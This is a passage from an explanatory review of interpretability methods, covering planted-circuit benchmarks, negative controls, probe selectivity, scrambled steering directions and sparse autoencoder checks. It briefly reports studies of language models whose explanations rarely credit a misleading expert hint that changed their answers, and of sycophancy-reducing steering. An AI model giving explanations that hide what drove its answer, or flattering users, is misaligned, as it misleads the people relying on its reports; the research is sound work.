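where U is a part with no variable assigned to it. Swapping U should leave the answer alone, so any change raises the loss. A third term rewards correct answers in ordinary runs. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap in the validation data had the right result, for the planted parts and the others alike. On test data, swapping a single part outside the circuit changed the output at most 9 percent of the time, and in most of the networks it never did.

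Swapping one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. If two outside parts can each supply the answer when the other fails, neither swap does any damage and the penalty stays at zero. For 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore picked each outside part with probability one half and swapped all the chosen parts together. This catches a pair of backups in a quarter of the draws. It is much less effective when a computation is spread over many parts, since ten mutual backups would all be swapped together in only about one draw in a thousand.

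### InterpBench

InterpBench is a public collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits. Eighty-five of them run Tracr programs, such as removing repeated tokens or checking whether a number is prime. The other runs a simplified version of the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

In one of two checks of whether the planted networks resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in networks that compute the fraction of "x" tokens. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 between the strictly trained network and an ordinarily trained one, and 6.87 between the compiled network and the ordinary one.

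The second check used ACDC, a circuit discovery method that works backwards from a network's output and discards connections whose removal has little effect. The team disabled everything ACDC discarded, at a range of thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracies of strictly trained and ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80, while those of compiled and ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.57.

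These checks favour trained plants over compiled ones, but they are not very demanding. The distribution of weights does not depend on how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the entries of a trained matrix preserves it exactly. Plants made without the strictness penalty looked slightly more natural on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. If the difference is real, assurance and match conflict here too, because the penalty that makes the circuit certain also makes the network less typical.

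They then graded five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main networks. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC did best overall:

| Method compared with ACDC | How it works | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Learns which parts to keep | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
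| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Smooths the gradient estimate | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The last column compares a randomly chosen ACDC score with one from the other method, where 0.5 would mean no difference. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good.

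Edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because the mechanisms were planted. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right output. A method that relies on gradients might do better on an ordinary network. However, the version with integrated gradients also relies on them, and it did well.

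Researchers still use the collection to test new methods. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose finding circuits by sparse regression on recorded activations, without interventions. On 16 planted networks and the task about names, their method recovered circuits about as accurately as the two gradient-based patching methods, with much less computation. They counted the connections on which the recovered and true circuits disagree, which combines wrongly included connections with missed ones. Researchers need a separate count of the wrongly included ones to judge how far to trust a positive result.

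### Known parts without a known algorithm

All these networks do small artificial tasks. A benchmark from October 2026 is closer to ordinary language but offers less certainty. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to the layer's output at each token. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors.

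Because so few neurons can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Descriptions of these neurons written by a language model, like those that Heap and colleagues scored, predicted with 86.6 percent accuracy whether a new passage would activate a neuron, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was 60.5 percent for an ordinary network with the same loss and 66.7 percent for one with the same number of neurons.

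The known vectors let researchers grade methods that claim to recover a network's features. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, which works from a layer's input instead of its output. For each true vector, they found the most similar learned one. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder still reconstructed the output well, with a normalised error of only 0.038, so good reconstruction was poor evidence that it had found the true vectors, even in a network that fits its assumptions exactly.

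This score starts from the true vectors, so it measures how well a method recovers them. It does not penalise false positives, which are directions that match nothing in the network.

Nobody planted an algorithm in the Sparse Transformer, but researchers used ablation to trace its prediction of "eat", in a sentence about a hungry boy, to a circuit of 11 neurons. The model can therefore serve as a positive control for claims about single features. It can't be used to grade a test for look-ahead or planning, because we don't know whether it does either.

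### Same behaviour, different algorithms

The most useful negative control for a network with a planted mechanism is a second network that gives the same answers using a different algorithm. The two can share their architecture, inputs and training method. If a test for the mechanism gives different results on them, the difference cannot be due to task performance, because both perform equally well.

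In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 networks with planted mechanisms. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for repeated values by counting. Sun and Toneva compiled each algorithm with Tracr, then used strict training to make 100 networks that run it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All of the networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

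Lists of three numbers are enough to see how two of the algorithms differ:

| List | Sorted list | Gaps between neighbours | Answer by sorting | How many numbers are smaller than each | Answer by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Yes, the gaps are equal | 2, 0, 1 | Yes, no count repeats |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0 | No, the gaps differ | 0, 1, 1 | No, a count repeats |

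An interchange intervention can distinguish the sorting algorithm from the counting algorithm. For example, with 3, 1, 2 as the base and 1, 2, 2 as the source, the intervention replaces only the third entry of the base's intermediate list with the third entry of the source's. Under the sorting algorithm, 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 2, and the answer changes to "no". Under the counting algorithm, the third entry is 1 in both lists, so the answer stays "yes".

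Sun and Toneva used a different measure, congruity, which does not require the researcher to know either algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the output, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Congruity is 1 if neither resemblance tends to be closer and 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

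The choice of alternative determines how hard the test is. A counting network is an easy negative control for a claim about sorting, while a network that sorts the list but checks it differently is much harder. A researcher who wants to claim that a network uses a particular sorting algorithm needs to include the harder control.

The alternative also has to lack the mechanism in the claim, and a different algorithm can still contain it. Tracr's sorting program begins by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, because that count gives the number's place in the sorted list. One of the two counting algorithms has the same first step. A network that runs that algorithm would be a contaminated control for the claim that a network computes these counts, but still a good control for the claim that the network then moves the numbers into order.

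One network may also fit several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several algorithms could be aligned with the same network. So training a network to match the counting algorithm does not by itself prove that the sorting algorithm fails to describe it. Strict training helps, because it leaves few places outside the planted circuit where a second algorithm could influence the answer. Swaps like the one above help more, because the two algorithms predict different results and the network's output can match only one.

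Pairs of this kind would be useful in the dispute about whether Leela looks ahead or relies on stored patterns. Some chess endgames have so few pieces that a table can list the best move in every position. For one of these endgames, a researcher could train one network to compute a move, the reply and the move after that as separate variables, and another to recognise the type of position and retrieve its move. Both would play the same moves. If patching the third-move square affected the second network as much as the first, the patching result on Leela would not be evidence that it looks ahead rather than relying on stored patterns. The critic of the Leela experiments predicted roughly this outcome.

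### Counting the errors

Suppose a researcher sets a threshold and then applies the test to 50 networks planted with the claimed algorithm and 50 that run alternatives. The test is positive on 45 of the first group and none of the second.

Sensitivity is the share of networks with the mechanism that the test detects, here 45/50, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of networks without the mechanism on which the test is positive. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in 50 networks is (1 − f)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

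f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

so the 95 percent upper bound is about 6 percent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of networks. To bring the bound down to 1 percent, the researcher would need about 300 alternatives without a single false positive. The same kind of calculation for sensitivity gives a lower bound of about 80 percent.

These bounds assume that the 50 networks are independent draws from the population of interest. In practice, many will be copies of the same few algorithms with different random seeds. If the 50 alternatives are ten copies each of five algorithms, and the test tends to give the same result for every copy of an algorithm, the effective sample size is closer to 5 than to 50. The upper bound for a sixth algorithm is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. Adding algorithms therefore tightens the bound much more than adding seeds. The alternatives should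 also include the rival explanations people actually propose, since the test may distinguish the claimed algorithm from a hundred irrelevant ones but not from a serious rival.

Two networks that are each 96 percent accurate on a yes-or-no task can disagree on up to 8 percent of inputs. A test might detect these disagreements, so the researcher should either restrict it to inputs where the networks agree or use networks that make the same mistakes.

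### Are planted networks too unlike trained ones?

A compiled network is unusually easy to interpret because most of its weights are zero and each variable has its own directions, whereas trained networks tend to overlap many features in the same activations. A method could succeed by exploiting these properties. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and regard a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Consistent with this concern, ACDC generally found circuits more easily in the compiled networks than in the strictly trained versions.

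One response is to make the compiled network messier, but this may change its algorithm. Lindner and colleagues compressed their networks' activations into fewer dimensions by training a projection while keeping all other weights fixed. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled version used a separate direction for each possible position. The researchers could no longer assume that their program described the network exactly.

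Strict training avoids the worst of this because it checks the algorithm throughout, but it checks only with the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit often affected the output. In one network, the median outside part changed the output 75 percent of the time. Much of this may be harmless, since the penalty allows a part to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes, but they could not explain every case. A false positive under zero ablation may therefore come from the planted network rather than the method being tested.

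Training by interchange interventions also gives an unfair advantage to tests based on them. A network trained until all swaps match the algorithm will score close to 100 percent on interchange intervention accuracy when the test uses the same assignment of variables. That score is a poor measure of the test's sensitivity on networks that learned the algorithm without such training. Networks that researchers have reverse-engineered by other means, such as the one that adds by rotation, are better positive controls for these tests. The alternative networks are still useful as negative controls, because nobody trained them to match the claimed algorithm.

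### Do the error rates carry over?

The network being studied may be thousands of times larger than the networks with planted mechanisms and do many tasks at once, whereas each InterpBench network runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues reply that a method which fails on these easy cases will not be reliable on a large language model. That inference is reasonable if the failure doesn't come from a peculiarity of the planted networks, such as their small gradients, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a large model.

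The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, who measured the same kind of error on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models. They examined faithfulness, the usual score for a proposed circuit. To calculate it, a researcher replaces the signals outside the circuit and measures how closely the output still matches the intact network's. Geng and colleagues took the planted or published circuit for each task and exchanged some of its components for others, which gave many circuits of equal size. They counted an error whenever the score preferred the circuit that reproduced fewer of the network's answers on new inputs. Their rates for comparisons between altered circuits give these medians and ranges:

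| Replacement for the outside signals | Ten planted networks | Four tasks in trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another input | 1.9% (0.7 to 16.3) | 5.9% (4.4 to 7.8) |
| Average activations | 4.5% (1.1 to 21.6) | 16.5% (6.2 to 24.7) |
| Zeros | 24.5% (8.4 to 70.2) | 26.7% (18.6 to 53.4) |

The type of error and the warning about zeros carried over from the planted networks to the trained models, but the error rates carried over less well. With the first two replacements, the median rate was more than three times as high in the trained models, so a researcher who relied on the planted networks would probably have been too confident. Three is not a reliable correction factor for other cases, because it comes from only four trained tasks and the ranges overlapped. These rates also measure errors in ranking circuits, and the false positive rate of a test for an algorithm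 might transfer better or worse.

Sun and Toneva found more encouraging evidence when, after trying congruity on their planted networks, they applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Researchers had previously concluded that models within each family share a circuit for this task and that the two families use different ones. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which is consistent with that conclusion. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less alike even if the models ran the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only speculate about why.

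Planting the same pair of algorithms in networks of increasing size, including some that also learn to predict ordinary text, would test transfer more directly. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting several circuits in each network as a first step. If the false positive rate stays flat as the networks grow, researchers have some basis for extending it to the target. If it climbs, the rate from the smallest networks is too low for the target.

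## Can the control be made inside the trained network itself?

Every control network discussed so far differs from the target in more than the mechanism. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the same trained network and analysis, scrambling only the variable that the claim is about, and measuring how far the original result exceeds the scrambled one. This removes the need to find a network without the mechanism, but the researcher has to make sure that the scrambling breaks the link between the variable and the network's activations, which is harder than it sounds.

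### Arbitrary labels for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this idea for probes. A simple probe could identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, with about 97 percent accuracy, but the probe might have learned much of the task itself.

They therefore created a control task. They gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones:

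| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes.

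Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from a comparison with a random network. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, a linear probe scored 96.3 percent on the real tags, compared with 96.6 percent on ELMo's second trained layer. Training the layers seemed to have added almost nothing. However, selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layers and 31.4 on the trained one. Because the probe had more trouble memorising words from the trained layer, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on something that layer had learned.

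This inference relies on the score on arbitrary tags reflecting the network as well as the probe. A probe can memorise tags only for words it can recognise, and words are easier to recognise from some activations than from others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 percent on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Another test had suggested that the method was very selective, and the paper questions the assumption that success on arbitrary tags must come from the probe alone.

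*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. High selectivity therefore makes it unlikely that the probe only memorised words, but the probe itself could still have inferred the part of speech from context.

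The right way to scramble depends on the rival explanation being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the true labels than on these shuffled ones, so they must have detected more than position.

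### A hint that changes the answer

Eftekharizadeh extended this approach from probes to interventions, to test whether a language model uses the cause of its answer when explaining it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this hint raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations credited the hint in at most 6.4 percent of cases.

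An explanation could depend on the hint without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh ran each question with two hints that named different wrong options, X and X′, and always asked the model to explain the answer X. The difference between the activations in the two runs is

d = β(X′) − β(X) + noise

where β(X) is what naming option X adds to the activations. Anything peculiar to the question cancels out. Fitting the β terms to many questions gives a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted differences had an R² of 0.95 on questions left out of the fitting, so the activations clearly contained information about which option the hint named.

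The next step was to erase the component of an activation h along the direction v, leaving h − ⟨h, v⟩v. Eftekharizadeh measured how far this moved the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint from X to X′. The specificity of the result is

effect of the hint direction − effect of the control direction.

For the main control, Eftekharizadeh relabelled the options at random, separately for each question, and fitted new directions to the same activation differences.

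Erasing the true hint direction in Llama-3.2-3B had an effect of 0.0028 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, and it was the largest for any hint direction in the study. The scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. If we take 70 percent as typical, the true direction's effect exceeded the control's by less than 0.001. A rule fixed before the test required the control to reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, so the result failed.

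### Why random directions missed the problem

Eftekharizadeh also used random directions that matched the overall spread of the activations. The hint direction had a larger effect than these in all three random seeds.

The comparison with random directions rules out the rival explanation that any direction along which activations commonly vary would have the same effect. But a random direction isn't specific to the hints. A scrambled direction is a weighted combination of the measured differences between hints, so it can include anything that changes when one hint replaces another, even something that doesn't identify the option.

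*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives another example. Removing three fitted directions from a medical language model's activations lowered a probe's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the directions were fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other, removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The original drop came from overfitting, which a comparison with random directions cannot reveal because random directions are not fitted to the data.

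### Checking the size of each edit

Two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes. If an activation is (3, 0.5), erasing its component along the first axis removes 3, while erasing its component along the second removes 0.5. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the change each intervention made.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the median edit along a scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the edit along the hint direction. Larger edits therefore cannot explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Edits along the random directions were about 1.9 times as large as those along the hint direction but had less effect.

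The audit mattered most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed the test. It passed on an intervention that replaces the activation's component along the hint direction with its value from the run with the other hint. The effect was 0.00047, larger than the effects of both controls in all three seeds. But the edits along the hint direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones.

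Some imbalance is expected with this intervention, because each replacement changes the activation by the amount the two runs differ along the chosen direction, and the fitting searches for directions along which they differ. When Eftekharizadeh erased the component instead, the edits were similar in size, and the effect of the hint direction was indistinguishable from zero.

The experiment also has a confound that equal edit sizes would not remove. The answer being explained is always X, so changing the hint from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer. The effect could come from this agreement rather than the option named. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass because it met the rules set in advance, and lists both alternative explanations alongside it.

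### Why failure means only "not established"

A failed control doesn't show that the explanation ignores the hint. Each test covered one direction, at one token and in one layer, while the model could use the hint at several tokens at once or encode it non-linearly. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the hint was easiest to recover, to avoid picking the layer with the most favourable intervention result. This tends to select an early layer, such as layer 2 in Llama-3.2-3B, that is close to the words of the hint, and the model may use the information elsewhere.

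A test may also be too imprecise to detect a small effect. In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the prediction by 0.194 when the copied activations came from a run with the same hint, and by 0.189 when the hint was different. The first number alone would suggest that information about the hint had carried over, but the effect was almost the same with either hint.

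Part of that effect came from misaligned tokens. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This result is still compatible with a real effect about 2 percent as large as the natural one.

### When scrambling leaves the variable in place

A control can also fail because the scrambling did not remove the variable. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how often this happens with a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The direction is the average activation difference over 128 pairs of contrasting examples. To scramble it, they randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference and averaged again.

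Suppose every pair had the same difference, d. The scrambled average would then be a multiple of d, and rescaling it to a standard length would give d or −d, unless the signs cancelled exactly. Using more pairs would not help, because the average would tend to get shorter but rescaling would restore its length.

Real differences vary, so the problem is less extreme. In general, the typical cosine similarity between the scrambled and true directions is roughly

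A = (typical size of a pair's difference along the true direction) / (typical total size of a pair's difference).

A was 0.61 for this direction, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. About a quarter of the 320 scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the true one, whereas random directions were nearly perpendicular to it. Four scrambled directions had a larger effect than the true one, enough to fail the test at the chosen threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the true direction, so these supposed controls were close copies of it.

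Luo and colleagues did not reverse the verdict, but they recommend reporting A and the cosines alongside it. The average effect of the scrambled directions could hide the problem, because about as many of them point against the true direction as along it. In a later experiment, the researchers assigned eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs, which cancels anything all the pairs share.

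A comparable check on Llama-3.2-3B would be to calculate the cosines between the scrambled and true hint directions. If the cosines were high, the scrambled directions might have reproduced most of the effect because they still carried information about the hint.

Steering directions can pass this kind of test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four language models. These directions had substantially larger effects than directions fitted to shuffled labels.

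### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders also produce good results on networks with random weights, but a researcher can test them on the trained network too, by randomising part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

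- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several measures. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant feature. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The following results are for one autoencoder design on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

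| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For interpretability, the headline comparison is 0.87 for a restricted version against 0.90 for full training.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions match the fully trained ones. Their headline figures use the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version did best on all of them. Across three experimental setups (two layers of Gemma and one of Llama), full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Training the whole autoencoder usually helps, but often by so little that a good score is poor evidence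 that the directions are the network's own features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose the unit vector r is a feature's random starting direction and the unit vector f is a useful direction perpendicular to it. Then 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine of 0.8 with r, which the rule allows, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction, so each feature can move a long way towards a useful one.

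A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with f to about 0.31. With that limit, reconstruction fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore don't depend much on this loophole. They may still depend on the encoder, which is trained without restriction in both versions that restrict the decoder.

Some trained autoencoders clearly outperform random ones. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the frozen decoder to two sets of numerical summaries of satellite data. On one set, with 16 features active, the trained autoencoder left 8.4 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 47 percent for the frozen version. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained autoencoder with a random dictionary of the same width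 and sparsity. The trained autoencoder did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, well above the minimum set in advance.

### A test with known features

In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on data whose true features they knew, much as other researchers do with planted circuits. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 features from a list of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real language models. They then gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

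All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none, though they still reproduced about 67 percent of the variation. As with the Sparse Transformer, accurate reconstruction was weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the right features.

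The artificial task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in a language model's thousands, so they are harder to tell apart. It is easier in another respect, because the artificial features occurred independently of each other. TopK's success also did not carry over to Gemma, where restricted versions of TopK again scored close to the fully trained one.

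Another check is whether autoencoders trained with different random seeds find the same directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between their directions with the similarity between random dictionaries. With limited training compute, the similarity could stay within 1.5 percent of the random level even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

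### Random circuits of the same size

For a claim about a circuit, the corresponding control is a random set of connections of the same size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built these sets by following random paths from the network's input to its output until they had enough connections. They compared each published circuit with 100 random ones.

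One of their tests requires a circuit to reproduce the full network's performance better than at least 90 percent of random circuits do. Because the test samples only 100 random circuits, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 5 percent level. Beating 95 isn't enough, because a circuit better than exactly 90 percent of all random circuits would beat 95 or more of the sample about 5.8 percent of the time.

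The four circuits from trained models did well on this test. The circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary, and another that continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, even outperformed random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole network. But a circuit can outperform random ones and still contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and a fifth of those in the circuit for names, with little loss.

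A second test compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four published circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the network. A circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code failed when the random circuits could include any connection in the network.

Shi and colleagues suggest that removing random circuits can do so much damage because those circuits may share connections with the published circuit. If every connection in the published circuit is essential, removing a random circuit that contains even a few of them will do similar harm, which makes it a contaminated control. Drawing random circuits from the rest of the network avoids this overlap, but it makes the test easier for the published circuit to pass, because the remaining connections may have little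 to do with the task.

Random components make a closer control when they resemble the suspected ones. In the experiment on hints, Eftekharizadeh compared the most important components with random ones of the same type from the same layers. The most important components recovered 1.85 times as much of the hint's effect on the explanation as the random ones, short of the factor of 2 required in advance.

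### Specific to a variable, but not to an algorithm

Suppose a researcher fits directions in Leela's activations for the square where the third move lands. As a control, the researcher shuffles these squares among puzzles with the same first move and fits the directions again. If edits along the original directions change Leela's choice of move much more than equally large edits along the directions fitted to shuffled squares, this is good evidence that the network uses information about the third-move square in particular.

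The result would not show how Leela obtained that information. Look-ahead and stored patterns would both pass, since both use information about that square. The same problem arises with the networks that check a list for repeated numbers by sorting or by counting, since a direction for "contains a repeat" could pass the test in either network because both have to determine whether a number repeats.

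A scrambled control can help distinguish two algorithms only if it tests a variable that one of them computes and the other doesn't. For the lists, that could be the third number in sorted order. For Leela, it might be the set of squares that Black's pieces would guard after replying to the first move. A network that looks ahead may well compute this, while one that relies on stored patterns has less need to. If interventions on this variable changed Leela's choice no more than interventions on a scrambled version did, that would somewhat weaken the claim that Leela looks ahead, though it might still do so using other variables.

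## How much does a control prove if it may contain the mechanism?

Every control so far either may contain the mechanism, like a weaker chess network, or is a poor match for the network being studied, like a random copy. We can use simple probability to calculate how much each defect distorts a comparison. The numbers in this section are invented for illustration unless they come from a named study.

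### What contamination does

Suppose a researcher applies a test with sensitivity s and false positive rate f to many control networks, and each control has a probability c of being contaminated. Contaminated controls test positive at rate s and the others at rate f, so the expected share of controls that test positive is

r = cs + (1 − c)f

A target that has the mechanism tests positive with probability s, so it exceeds the controls by

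s − r = (1 − c)(s − f)

Suppose a test's average result is s = 0.9 when the mechanism is present and f = 0.1 when it is absent. A target with the mechanism then exceeds clean controls by 0.8. If half the controls also contain the mechanism, their average result r rises from 0.1 to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the gap halves to 0.4.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a positive result if the target has the mechanism, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a positive result turns even odds into a 90 percent probability that the target has the mechanism. A researcher who believes all the controls are clean will use r = 0.5 in place of f = 0.1 and get a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives a probability of only 64 percent.

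| Contaminated controls | Controls that test positive | Gap to the target | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.80 | 9 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.72 | 5 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.60 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| All | 90% | 0 | 1 |

Even a small fraction of contaminated controls can greatly reduce the apparent likelihood ratio, s/r, where s is the test's positive rate when the mechanism is present and r is its positive rate among the controls. If a fraction c of the controls contain the mechanism, r is at least cs, so the ratio can't exceed 1/c. With 10 percent contamination, the ratio is at most 10, even for a test that never gives a false positive. Contamination also weakens a significance test that ranks the target among its controls. If five of 100 controls are contaminated and outscore the target, p is at least 6/101, or about 0.059.

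Contamination makes a good test look worse than it is, so it can hide true findings, but it can't explain a low positive rate among the controls. If only 5 percent of the controls test positive and the test's sensitivity s is 0.9, then its false positive rate f is at most 0.05, and the contaminated share of controls c is at most 0.05/0.9, or about 6 percent. This reasoning assumes that the test is as sensitive on contaminated controls as on the target, so it fails if the controls contain an early form of the mechanism that the test misses.

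A high rate of positive controls is harder to interpret. A rate of 0.5 could come from a good test and half-contaminated controls, or from clean controls and a test with f = 0.5. A researcher who knew c and s could solve for the false positive rate:

f = (r − cs)/(1 − c)

But the likelihood ratio is very sensitive to c. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.9, it is 3.9 if c = 0.4 and 81 if c = 0.55. Nobody can estimate the chance that a weak chess network looks ahead with anything like that precision.

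Weak play is a particularly poor guide to c. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* includes a tournament between versions of Leela that choose their moves from different layers. Choosing the move one layer before the end lowered the rating from 2268 to 1670, which means the weaker version should score about 3 percent against the full network by the usual rating formula. But the weaker version contains the attention head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third-move square.

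### What a poor match does

With a random copy, c is close to zero, but its false positive rate may differ from that of a trained network. Suppose the test is positive on 10 percent of random networks, but on 60 percent of trained networks that don't look ahead, because they store tactical patterns involving the same squares. Trained networks without look-ahead then test positive 50 percentage points more often than the random controls. A researcher who uses the random networks' false positive rate calculates a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, but the correct ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a positive result therefore raises the probability of look-ahead to 60 percent, not 90 percent.

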